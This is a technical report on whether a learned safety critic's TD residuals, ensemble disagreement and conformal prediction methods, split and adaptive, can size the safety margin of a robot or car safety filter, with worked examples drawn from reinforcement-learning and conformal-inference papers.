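# Can a learned safety critic's own residuals be trusted to size its safety margin?

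## What a learned safety critic is and why it needs a margin

A safety critic is a learned function, in practice a neural network, that scores how safe a state or an action is, taking the future into account. Engineers put it inside a safety filter, which lets a controller act while the critic's score is high and overrides the controller when the score drops too low. A critic trained on limited data makes errors, so a filter that switches exactly at the score marking failure will sometimes switch too late. The threshold therefore has to be set higher than that score, and the difference is the safety margin. One way to size the margin is to use error signals that the learned model produces as it runs, namely the mismatch between its successive scores and the disagreement among several models trained for the same task. The question is whether such a margin protects against the errors that make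 the filter switch too late.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, trained a critic for a simulated car that moves at constant speed among two round obstacles and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. The nominal policy, the controller that pursues the task, steers toward the goal and ignores the obstacles. The system also uses a world model, a learned model that encodes observations into compact "latent" states and predicts the next state. At every step, the world model encodes a bird's-eye picture of the scene, and the critic scores the steering command that the nominal policy proposes. If the score is high enough, the car carries out the command. Otherwise, a backup policy steers for that step, choosing the command the critic scores highest. Huriot and colleagues do not assume the backup is perfect.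 It inherits the critic's mistakes, and adding a margin can only make it take over earlier, not improve how it steers.

### The value that the critic estimates

The car's critic estimates a quantity from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. The starting point is a function l(s) that gives the present distance to failure in state s, positive outside the failure region and negative inside it. The safety value of s is the smallest distance the system will ever reach from s onwards if it behaves as well as it can:

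V(s) = max over policies of ( min over all times t ≥ 0 of l(sₜ) )

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the safety value as how close the robot comes to failure "despite its best efforts". A car that is 4 metres from an obstacle and can at best pass it at 1 metre has a safety value of 1. If even its hardest turn would hit the obstacle, the value is negative, although the car is still 4 metres away.

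The worst moment is either now or later, so the value can be written recursively. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for several kinds of robot, gives it as V(s) = min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) }, where s′ is the state that follows action a. For small systems, a computer can solve this equation on a grid of states, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have deployed grid methods on systems with at most six state variables. A system that steers from camera images has far more, so researchers use learning instead.

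Learning runs into a technical obstacle. The recursion is not a contraction: applying it repeatedly need not pull two different guesses about V towards each other, so a training procedure has no unique answer to settle on. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, got round this with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Write Q(s, a) for the critic's score of action a in state s. The discounted safety backup trains Q(s, a) towards

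target = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

*λ-Reachability* (2026) points out that γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ the episode stops now and only the present distance counts; otherwise, the worse of the present and future distances counts. Training computes a target for each recorded step and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between its score and the target. The target contains the critic's own score for the next state, so the critic learns partly from itself.

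As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the original one, but at any γ below 1 the two differ, and the discounted value can have the wrong sign. Suppose γ is 0.98, as in the car experiment, the present distance is 5, and the best score at the next state is −0.05, which means the car will just clip the obstacle whatever it does. The target is then 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × (−0.05) = 0.051, so the state gets a positive score even though a collision is unavoidable, and this happens without any learning error. More generally, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes some discounted formulations for gaining the contraction by changing what the value means.

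Other critics predict the probability of failure, or an accumulated cost, instead of a distance. Much of the reinforcement learning work on safety critics goes back to three papers from 2020. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained a critic to estimate the discounted probability of a later failure, in a setting where failures did little harm, and then barred the agent on new tasks from any action whose estimate exceeded a threshold. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) added a separate recovery policy that takes over above the threshold, the same structure as the car's filter. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treated failures as a cost whose expected total must stay under a limit, and built caution into the critic itself by deliberately training it to overestimate the probability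 of failure. In all three papers a high score means danger, so the harmful error is underestimation. From here on, this report uses the distance-based convention, in which a high score means safety and the harmful error is overestimation.

### The fixed margin

The simplest filter compares the score with a constant ε:

- if Q(s, nominal action) ≥ ε, the nominal policy acts;
- if Q(s, nominal action) < ε, the backup policy acts.

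Seo and colleagues describe a close variant that uses the world model to predict the next state and compares that state's value with a margin near zero.

If the critic never overestimated the true value by more than ε, every action that passed this test would leave the system able to avoid failure. But the usual way of choosing ε has little to do with the size of the overestimates. In the car experiment, the trained critic's scores ran from −7.5 to 27.5, and Huriot and colleagues set ε to 0.1, about 0.3% of that range, because it gave the best balance in trials between safety and reaching the goal. The same procedure gave 0.01 in their second test environment. A constant tuned this way suits the conditions of the trials, but it may be far too small in regions that the training data covers poorly, where Huriot and colleagues expect a learned value to be more wrong. If the margin is made very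 large everywhere, the filter intervenes all the time and the car never gets anywhere. Ideally, the margin would match the critic's overestimation in the current state.

### Three measures of error

"The critic's error" can mean several things, which an invented example helps distinguish. Suppose the car is 4 metres from an obstacle and the critic gives going straight a score of 2.0. After the car goes straight, the best available score in the new state is 1.9. With γ = 0.98, the target is 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 1.9 = 1.942. Four more critics, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, score the same action at 1.9, 1.95, 2.05 and 2.1. In fact, the car was already going too fast for its turning circle, and even the best steering would have carried it half a metre into the obstacle.

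| Quantity | Calculation | Size | When it becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement: the spread of several models' predictions | 2.1 − 1.9 | 0.2 | before the car moves |
| TD residual: the score minus the one-step target | 2.0 − 1.942 | 0.058 | one step later |
| Value error: the score minus the true value (here undiscounted) | 2.0 − (−0.5) | 2.5 | after a rollout, if at all |

The Bellman error is the TD (temporal difference) residual at a given state and action, averaged over possible next states. A margin of 0.2 is larger than the residual and equal to the disagreement, but it still allows this action. Only a margin above 2.0 would have stopped it. The residual can be small compared with the value error because the next score may contain the same overestimate as the present one, and subtracting them removes most of it. Similarly, five networks trained on the same data can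 all make the same mistake.

People use the two smaller numbers, the residual and the disagreement, because the value error is harder to measure. Measuring it takes a rollout, a real or simulated run from the given state that lasts long enough to find the closest approach to failure. On a real road, the informative rollouts are the ones that end in a crash. And when the filter lets the nominal policy act, nobody observes what the backup policy would have achieved from the same state. A simulator can reset the car and run the backup policy, but that measures what this particular backup achieves, which may be worse than the best possible behaviour. This is arguably the more useful number, since this backup is the one that will be driving. The residual and the disagreement are available at every step without a reset or a crash, and unlike a constant ε, they may grow when the car enters unfamiliar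 territory.

### Split conformal prediction

A residual of 0.058 has no probability attached. The standard way to supply one is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a range with a stated coverage, which is how often the true quantity falls inside the range. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a way to make any model's rough uncertainty estimates rigorous. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a safety critic.

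1. Train the critic on one part of the data and then leave it alone.
2. On separate calibration data, compute a nonconformity score for each case, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. A natural choice is the critic's score minus the true value found by rollout, so that large numbers mean dangerous overestimates.
3. Sort the n nonconformity scores and take the k-th smallest, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the share of misses one is willing to allow, and the brackets mean rounding up.
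4. Call that number q. For a new case, predict that the true value is at least the critic's score minus q, and use q as the margin.

With 99 calibration scores and an allowed miss rate of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 1.3, the filter lets the nominal policy act only when the critic's score is at least 1.3.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof by counting. Add the new case's nonconformity score to the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new score from the rest, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the sorted list, and in 90 of those positions it is no larger than q. The probability of coverage is therefore 90%, or at least 90% if ties can occur. The proof requires no assumption about how good the critic is or how its errors are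 distributed. A bad critic gets a large q. With very few scores, the margin can be infinite. For example, with eight scores and 10% misses allowed, q would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, so no finite margin is possible.

The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage for a single set. With 99 continuous scores, the standard deviation is about three percentage points, and with 1,000 scores, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

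All of this applies to whatever quantity was used in step 2. If that was value errors from rollouts, q bounds the next value error, but if it was TD residuals, q bounds the next TD residual, which in the example above was about a fortieth of the value error. Both bounds are equally sound statistically, but only the first is directly relevant to hitting the obstacle.

Ensemble disagreement can instead be used only to vary the width of the range from one input to another. Angelopoulos and Bates divide each observed error by an uncertainty estimate u, such as the variance across an ensemble, calibrate the ratio to get q, and use q·u as the width. Observed errors still set the overall scale. If u is unrelated to the real errors, the range keeps its coverage but is wide in the wrong places.

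### What the guarantee requires and what it leaves open

The counting argument assumes exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though those draws depend on one another.

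Huriot and colleagues note that the successive states of a moving car are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. One remedy is to treat each run, rather than each step, as a single data point. Feldman and colleagues had a person watch a robot and stop it whenever its behaviour looked unsafe, and they kept only the final state of each stopped run. Separate runs with the same policy and the same distribution of starting states are independent, so those final states are exchangeable, and the resulting warning system has a guaranteed average miss rate. The guarantee no longer holds if the next run comes from different conditions, such as a new obstacle layout or different tyres. It may also fail once the engineer installs the new margin, since a filter that intervenes more often sends the car through different states. Adaptive conformal inference, an online version that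 widens its range after misses and narrows it after hits, does not require exchangeability, but it guarantees the miss rate only as a long-run average.

Even with perfect exchangeability, a safety filter can have 90% coverage and still fail in every dangerous situation. Suppose a car spends 90% of its time on open ground and 10% close to obstacles. If the margin always exceeds the critic's overestimate on open ground but never does close to obstacles, coverage is exactly 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates use the same arithmetic, with two groups of people, to distinguish marginal coverage, which averages over all cases, from conditional coverage, which must hold for every individual input. Conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, and no method can guarantee conditional coverage in general without further assumptions about the data.

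Calibrating separately near obstacles and on open ground partly solves the problem. It works only for groups chosen in advance, and it can leave a group with few scores. Of 99 calibration scores, about ten would come from near the obstacles, and with ten scores and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the formula already picks the largest score.

The filter also creates a selection problem, because an overestimate raises the score that the filter checks. Unsafe actions that the critic has badly overrated are therefore more likely to pass than those it has scored correctly. An unsafe action that passes always counts as a miss, so such actions make up at most 10% of all the cases scored. But if only a fifth of the proposed actions pass, the guarantee allows up to half of the passed actions to be unsafe.

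## Value functions with small Bellman error and large value error

In the invented car example, the residual was about a fortieth of the value error. The main analysis of how far the two can differ is *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022). It studies policy evaluation, which means learning the value of one fixed policy from recorded data, in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the true value is a discounted sum of future rewards rather than a closest approach to failure. Most of the argument rests on a single identity, which carries over to safety critics with one change.

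### How errors cancel

Write Qπ(s, a) for the true value under policy π, and Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Qπ(s, a) for the value error of the learned score Q. With r for the reward and E for the average over what can happen next, the true value satisfies the Bellman equation:

Qπ(s, a) = E[ r + γ·Qπ(s′, a′) ]

The Bellman error ε is the amount by which the learned value fails to satisfy the same equation:

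ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[ r + γ·Q(s′, a′) ]

Now replace Q by Qπ + Δ in both places. The rewards and the true values drop out, because they satisfy the Bellman equation, and what remains is

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ·E[ Δ(s′, a′) ]

The Bellman error is the current value error minus γ times the expected value error at the next step. Value errors of the same sign therefore largely cancel, and those of opposite sign add up.

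With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a critic that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If a critic is instead off by 1 in a random direction at each state, its expected error at the next state is zero, so its Bellman error is 1 in absolute value. The two critics' value errors are the same size, but their Bellman errors differ by a factor of 100. A critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1, the same size as that of the critic with random errors of 1. This is a problem for sizing a safety margin because consistent overestimates are the dangerous errors, and the Bellman error is only 1% of their size.

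The Bellman error does put some limits on the value error. If C is the largest absolute Bellman error over all states and actions, then

C / (1 + γ) ≤ largest absolute value error ≤ C / (1 − γ)

The upper limit follows from the identity, because the largest value error cannot exceed C plus γ times itself. With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest value error is between about 0.5 and 100. Fujimoto and colleagues show that both limits can be reached. The error reaches the upper limit when it is the same in every state, and the lower limit when the system alternates between two states whose errors are equal in size and opposite in sign. The same limits hold for average errors, provided the averages are taken over the states the policy itself visits.

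Even this wide range holds only if the Bellman error has been checked at every relevant state. Suppose that state s₀ always leads to state s₁ and that every reward is zero, so all true values are zero. The dataset contains only the step from s₀ to s₁. If the critic assigns the value C to s₀ and C/γ to s₁, the Bellman error at s₀ is C − γ·(C/γ) = 0, but the value error there is C, which can be any number. The data can't expose the wrong value at s₁ because no recorded step starts there. The same can happen whenever the policy may reach a state and action missing from the data, and for a car, the steps most likely to be missing are those just before a crash.

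### The experiments

Counterexamples like these might be rare in practice. To find out, Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions for five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The simulator and the evaluated policy were both deterministic, so the TD residual and the Bellman error were the same number. They compared three training methods:

- Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the scores at both ends of each step to shrink the squared residual.
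- Fitted Q-evaluation shrinks the same squared difference but holds the target still while it does so, then recomputes the target. The training of the car's safety critic resembles this one.
- Monte Carlo estimation fits the sums of rewards actually observed and does not use the Bellman equation.

The first comparison used a million on-policy steps (steps generated by the policy being evaluated). Residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error, followed by fitted Q-evaluation and then Monte Carlo. However, residual minimisation typically had the highest value error.

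They then collected data with noisy versions of the policy. The noise level sets both the probability of a completely random action and the spread of the noise added to the other actions. Each cell below gives the mean squared Bellman error, then the absolute value error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Robot and method | On-policy | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, residual minimisation | 0.96 / 0.03 | 2.02 / 0.36 | 0.09 / 0.50 |
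| HalfCheetah, fitted Q-evaluation | 38.96 / 0.03 | 1375.71 / 0.13 | 144.04 / 0.25 |
| Humanoid, residual minimisation | 1.11 / 0.06 | 0.53 / 0.69 | 0.07 / 0.63 |
| Humanoid, fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 / 0.02 | 137.83 / 0.03 | 483.69 / 0.10 |

On the humanoid at noise 0.5, fitted Q-evaluation had nearly 7,000 times the Bellman error of residual minimisation but about a sixth of its value error. On every noisy dataset, for all five robots, the method with the larger Bellman error estimated values more accurately.

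Missing transitions could explain the noisy results, so a further test ruled them out by training and evaluating on a single run of 1,000 steps, with every step in the data. On HalfCheetah, residual minimisation reached an average Bellman error of 0.41 but an average value error of 23.39, a ratio of 57. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the ratio was 77. Monte Carlo gave ratios between 0.7 and 1.5. In the plots, the errors keep the same sign for long stretches, which is the cancellation that the identity predicts. Fitted Q-evaluation fell in between, with ratios from 0.9 to about 12. That range is probably the better guide for safety critics, given how people train them, but a margin that is too small by a factor of 12 would still give little protection.

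### The same cancellation in a safety critic

The safety backup takes a minimum where ordinary reinforcement learning takes a sum, so the identity no longer holds exactly. The upper limit survives. If the best next score changes by some amount, min{ l, next score } changes by at most that amount, and the target changes by at most γ times as much. This is the contraction property, which *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) states as a theorem for a discounted reachability operator. In a deterministic system it gives

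largest value error ≤ (largest residual over all states and actions) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.98, the value error can be up to 50 times the largest residual. Even if no residual anywhere exceeded 0.1, the fixed margin in the car experiment, the critic could still overestimate the value by 5. The gap between the discounted value and the actual closest approach is additional.

A constant offset shows when the factor of 50 applies. Suppose the critic is c too high everywhere, and let v be the true best score at the next state. Subtracting the target from the critic's score gives

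residual = c − γ·( min{ l, v + c } − min{ l, v } )

If the danger lies ahead, the present distance l is larger than v + c, so each minimum is the future score. The minima then differ by c, and the residual is (1 − γ)·c. If the present distance is the smallest the car will reach, both minima equal l, so their difference is zero and the residual is c. Between these cases, the residual lies between (1 − γ)·c and c.

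Suppose a critic overestimates every value by c = 1.0, with γ = 0.98. A car is 4 metres from an obstacle it cannot avoid, and the best next state has a true value of −0.5. The car's true discounted value is 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × (−0.5) = −0.41, but the critic gives 0.59, which wrongly marks the car as safe. The critic gives the next state 0.5, so the target is 0.08 + 0.49 = 0.57 and the residual is only 0.02. A second car has passed an obstacle and is driving away, 1 metre from it now and 1.5 metres at the next step. Its true value is 1 and the critic gives 2. The target is 1 because the present distance caps it, so the residual is 1.0. The critic makes the same error in both cases, but the residual equals the full error only for the car that is driving away.

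A critic with a perfectly uniform offset would therefore produce a large residual once the car had passed an obstacle, and a filter that stored this residual could use it later. But real errors need not be uniform. While the danger is still ahead, the residual is zero whenever the error at each step is γ times the error at the next. For example, a critic can overestimate the value by 0.5 thirty-four steps before impact and by 1.0 at impact, yet have a residual of exactly zero at every step in between, so the residual gives no warning before the crash.

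### What it takes for residuals to bound the value error

Later work has mostly accepted the 2022 result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates the identity and the missing-data problem, and calls the residual a poor proxy for accuracy. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) lists the 2022 result alongside an older finding that minimising the residual works badly for policy search unless the data come from the states an optimal policy would visit.

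The most direct reply is *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, by Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023). They wanted to pick the best of many trained value functions from recorded data, and argued that earlier attempts had failed because they estimated the Bellman error badly or lacked varied data. Their guarantee requires every state-action pair to make up at least a fraction ψ of the data. The root-mean-square value error is then at most the root-mean-square Bellman error divided by (1 − γ)√ψ. If γ is 0.98 and the rarest pair makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, the multiplier is 1/(0.02 × 0.01) = 5,000. If a pair is missing, ψ is zero and the guarantee gives no bound, as the two-state example suggests.

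When the next state is partly random, the average squared residual exceeds the average squared Bellman error by the variance of the target, even with unlimited data. Tests in deterministic simulators do not reveal this problem, but even a perfect critic for a car on a slippery road would have large residuals. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) makes the more general point that recorded steps do not determine the Bellman error without further assumptions. Zitovsky and colleagues address this by training a second network to predict the average target, and their method selected good policies on several tasks, including Atari games. The method in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) instead searches for the average target in a small set built from candidate models of the environment.

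These methods may well rank critics correctly. Sizing a margin is harder because the filter needs the amount of overestimation in the car's current state, and that error can be large even when the ranking is good. Noise also makes sizing harder, since a residual can be far too large as well as far too small.

For small systems with known equations, it is possible to check every state. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, worked with a critic for a fixed time horizon, without discounting. They used a solver that searches the whole continuous range of states and times for a point where the residual exceeds a limit. If the solver finds one, training continues near that point. Once it can prove that none exists, the value error is at most

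ε₁ + ε₂ × (time left)

where ε₁ limits the error at the final time and ε₂ limits the residual of the differential equation that the value must satisfy. With ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.02 per second and five seconds left, the critic is off by no more than 0.11. This is a real margin derived from residuals. Their worked case, however, has only two state variables, position and velocity, and the solver needs the equations of motion. A car that steers from pictures through a learned world model has neither advantage.

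A more modest approach is to correct the critic's scores afterwards. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group states by predicted value and require the residuals in each group to average zero. They then fit a one-dimensional map from old scores to new ones that brings this about. They describe the condition as "not a guarantee of value accuracy", and their bound explains why:

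value error ≤ ( √K / (1 − γ) ) × ( calibration error + refinement error )

K measures how well the data cover the states the policy reaches, and equals 1 in the best case. The calibration error is the error that remains after averaging within each group. The refinement error is the error of the best predictor that uses only the critic's score. Suppose the critic gives 0.5 to two equally common kinds of state, one with a true value of 2 and the other with a true value of −1. The average is right, but half of these states lead to failure, and no function of the score can distinguish them from the other half.

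In a test on recorded Hopper data with eleven policies, recalibration reduced the calibration error by a little over a fifth, but it reduced the error in the policies' estimated values by only about 2%. In synthetic tests where training had stopped too early, it cut the mean squared value error by about 20%. Recalibration seems useful for a critic whose scores are in the right order but on the wrong scale. The theory covers discounted sums of rewards, so applying it to a safety critic, which estimates a minimum, would require a new proof.

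### Residuals summed over a whole run

The identity can also be read in the other direction: the value error now is the Bellman error now plus γ times the expected value error next. Applying this again and again gives

Δ(s₀, a₀) = E[ ε₀ + γ·ε₁ + γ²·ε₂ + … ]

where the average is over runs of the evaluated policy. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this is exact. For the constant offset at γ = 0.98, the sum is 0.02 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + …) = 0.02 × 50 = 1, the full value error. The signs matter, because with absolute values the sum is only an upper limit.

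There is some experimental support for using residuals this way. Fujimoto and colleagues compared value functions trained by the same algorithm and found that Bellman error and value error were positively correlated on-policy. The correlations were 0.74 to 0.99 for residual minimisation. For fitted Q-evaluation they were 0.72 to 0.81 on four robots but only 0.11 on the humanoid. An engineer who always trains critics in the same way might therefore be able to learn a conversion from residuals to value errors, but it would not hold after a change of policy. On test data with noise 0.1, all five correlations for residual minimisation were negative, and those for fitted Q-evaluation ranged from −0.90 to 0.85.

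*Some Supervision Required* (Tai, Terry and colleagues, 2022) regards the one-step error as a biased estimate of the critic's uncertainty. It replaces that error with the square root of the discounted sum of squared Bellman errors, which the critic network learns as an additional output. The paper uses this estimate to decide when a learning robot should copy a more experienced policy, and a rough signal may be enough for that. It would be too small as a safety margin, because when the critic's values are all off by 1.0 and γ = 0.98, even the exact sum gives only √(0.02² × 50), or about 0.14. The network also learns the sum from its own prediction at the next step, so the predicted sum can be far off even when its one-step error is small.

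Residuals computed over several steps reveal more of a constant offset in the critic than one-step residuals do. If the target uses h observed steps before it uses the critic's score again, an offset of c leaves a residual of (1 − γʰ)·c, as long as the danger is more than h steps ahead. At γ = 0.98 and c = 1.0, the residual is 0.18 for ten steps and 0.87 for a hundred. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) finds a corresponding improvement in training, where accumulated error scales with 1/(1 − γʰ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). At the same γ, using ten steps reduces this factor from 50 to about 5.5.

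*λ-Reachability* tested longer targets on safety critics for a walking humanoid robot. In simulation, critics trained on one-step targets classified 49% to 60% of the states that led to a violation as safe. With targets that spanned 100 steps on average, the figure was between 0.2% and 6.5%. All the critics were trained for the same 2,000 steps, so the one-step critics may have had too little training for information about a fall to reach earlier states. The gain was smaller on the real robot, where longer targets lowered the figure from 45% to 20% when people pushed it and from 72% to 31% when they threw balls at it.

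Those pushes and balls were needed to collect data near failures. In simulation, too, each episode began with a random disturbance that drove the robot towards an unsafe state, because ordinary walking would have produced few falls. *λ-Reachability* also had to assume that a run which ended safely would have stayed safe if it had continued, which may bias the labels. Unobserved outcomes after a run ends also make it difficult to predict ordinary returns, and *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds substitutes for the full return from truncated rollouts.

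For the car, the sum of residuals would have to follow the backup policy from a state near the obstacle to the closest approach, where the present distance replaces the critic's next score, even if the car crashes. But such a run already contains the distances needed to compute the backup's true value without any residuals, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does in simulation. A filter that sets its margin from residuals in normal driving, like that of Huriot and colleagues, mostly records steps that follow the nominal policy, while the critic's score assumes the best available steering from the next step onwards. The better the filter works, the fewer of its recorded steps come from the last moments before a collision.

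## Adaptive conformal inference on drifting data

Split conformal prediction sets its margin once, from calibration data that must be exchangeable with later data. Driving onto a wet road breaks this assumption, and the old margin may be too small for as long as the road stays wet. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed to keep adjusting the margin instead. They study forecasting, where at each step a model makes a prediction, the method puts a margin around it, and then the true value becomes known. They assume nothing about how the data arise or how fast they drift.

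### The update and its proof

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) takes its range from past nonconformity scores, as split conformal prediction does, but it changes the quantile as it goes. Let α be the target miss rate and α(t) a working miss rate, so that the range at step t uses the 1 − α(t) quantile of the past scores. Once the true value is known, miss(t) is 1 if it fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and

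α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − miss(t))

where λ is a step size. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.04, which moves the next range to a higher quantile, and a hit raises it by 0.01. Four hits cancel one miss, which is the right ratio for a 20% miss rate. If α(t) falls below 0 the range becomes infinite, and if it rises above 1 the range becomes empty.

The proof that the miss rate reaches its target has two steps. First, α(t) cannot stray far outside the interval from 0 to 1. A single update moves it by less than λ. Below 0, the infinite range cannot miss, so α(t) rises again; above 1, the empty range must miss, so α(t) falls. It therefore always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Second, add up all the updates from step 1 to step T. The intermediate values cancel in pairs (the sum "telescopes"), which leaves

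miss rate − α = ( α(1) − α(T+1) ) / (λT)

The numerator is bounded and the denominator keeps growing, so the miss rate converges to α on every possible sequence of data. After T steps,

|miss rate − α| ≤ ( max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + λ ) / (λT)

With α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and a starting value of 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.85/(0.05·T), so the miss rate may be off by up to 0.17 after 100 steps and up to 0.017 after 1,000.

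Most of that allowance is for too few misses, which do no harm to safety. Too many misses are dangerous, but α(T+1) cannot fall below −0.05, so the number of misses can exceed 20% of the steps by at most (0.2 + 0.05)/0.05 = 5, however long the run. There can be at most 25 misses in the first 100 steps and 205 in the first 1,000. This is a strong result for a method that assumes nothing about the data, but it limits only the number of misses, not when they happen.

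### Stock prices and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on two forecasting problems, with a target of 90% coverage and λ = 0.005. In the first, they predicted the daily volatility of share prices with a standard financial model, refitted each day to the last 1,250 trading days. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days and compared ACI with a version that held α(t) at 0.1.

They examined twelve stocks and displayed four on which the fixed version clearly failed. Its coverage strayed far from 90%, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage varied no more than would be expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. Over a 500-day window, that expected variation has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points.

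The second problem was predicting Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 US counties on election night in 2020. Gibbs and Candès ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate the order in which results arrive. Measured over windows of 300 counties, the fixed version's coverage dropped sharply where the time zone changed, while ACI's stayed close to 90% throughout.

These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. At λ = 0.005, α(t) can move from one end of its interval to the other within 500 days, so the theorem alone would allow misses on about half the days in a window. The rest of the performance came from the volatility score, which divides the prediction error by the predicted volatility and so kept a fairly steady distribution in calm and turbulent markets. When Gibbs and Candès used the undivided error instead, ACI's coverage swung much more widely around 90%,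 although the theorem holds equally for both scores.

### What a correct average allows

An extreme case shows how misses can cluster. Suppose that, with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 again, the prediction errors shrink steadily for 80 steps. Every step is a hit, and α(t) climbs from 0.2 to 1.0, so the range becomes very narrow. If the errors then jump and keep growing, so that each is larger than any before it, every finite range misses. α(t) falls below 0 only after 26 misses in a row. The miss rate over the 106 steps is 24.5%, which is within the guarantee, but all the misses come directly after the shift. A car that drives away from one obstacle and towards another could produce this kind of pattern.

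Average coverage can also match the target when the ranges contain no information. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, prove that a method can reach exactly the target coverage using only infinite and empty ranges. For 80% coverage, it could output an infinite range on four steps and an empty one on the fifth. As a safety filter, this would hand control to the backup policy for four steps and then let the nominal policy do anything on the fifth, regardless of road conditions.

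The proof doesn't depend on the score either. It uses only the facts that an infinite range never misses and an empty one always does, so the miss rate would converge to its target even if the score were a random number unrelated to the car. Huriot and colleagues apply ACI to a critic's TD residuals, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies it to a world model's errors in predicting latent states. The guarantee therefore covers those residuals and prediction errors, but not value errors.

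A poor model or score leads to a wider range. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study on COVID-19 data, found that conformal sets with 84% to nearly 100% coverage in validation covered from 12% to 100% of later cases. ACI restored average coverage under severe shift, but the prediction sets became much less informative. In a safety filter, the equivalent is a margin so wide that the backup policy is in control most of the time.

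A correct average over time also doesn't protect any particular kind of state. As in the earlier example, a car's margin could fail every time it nears an obstacle, and the average would still be correct if the car spent enough time elsewhere. Guaranteeing coverage at each individual input, without assumptions about the data, would require ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input, as Sun explains in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022).

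### Methods that adapt faster

Later methods address several of these weaknesses, starting with the choice of the step size λ. A small λ reacts slowly to a shift, and a large one makes the range swing between too wide and too narrow. In a simplified model of drift, Gibbs and Candès found that the best λ is about √(2d), where d is the average change per step in the ideal value of α(t). If d is 0.0000125, the best λ is 0.005, and drift four times as fast doubles it. In practice, nobody knows d in advance.

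*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023; first released in 2022) introduces DtACI, which sets the step size automatically. DtACI runs eight copies of ACI with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and averages their working miss rates, giving more weight to copies that have done well recently. At every step, it also spreads a small share of the weight evenly across the copies, so that one with a large step size can quickly dominate the average after a sudden change.

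DtACI also bounds its error over any stretch of a chosen length n, not just over the whole run. The bound has one term for the drift within the stretch and another that shrinks like √(log n / n). At n = 500, the length used to tune the method, the second term is about 0.11 before constants. This is an improvement for a forecaster who cares about the last two years, but it gives no useful limit on the error in the last ten steps before a collision. With constant settings, DtACI also loses exact convergence to the target, although the bias was negligible in the tests.

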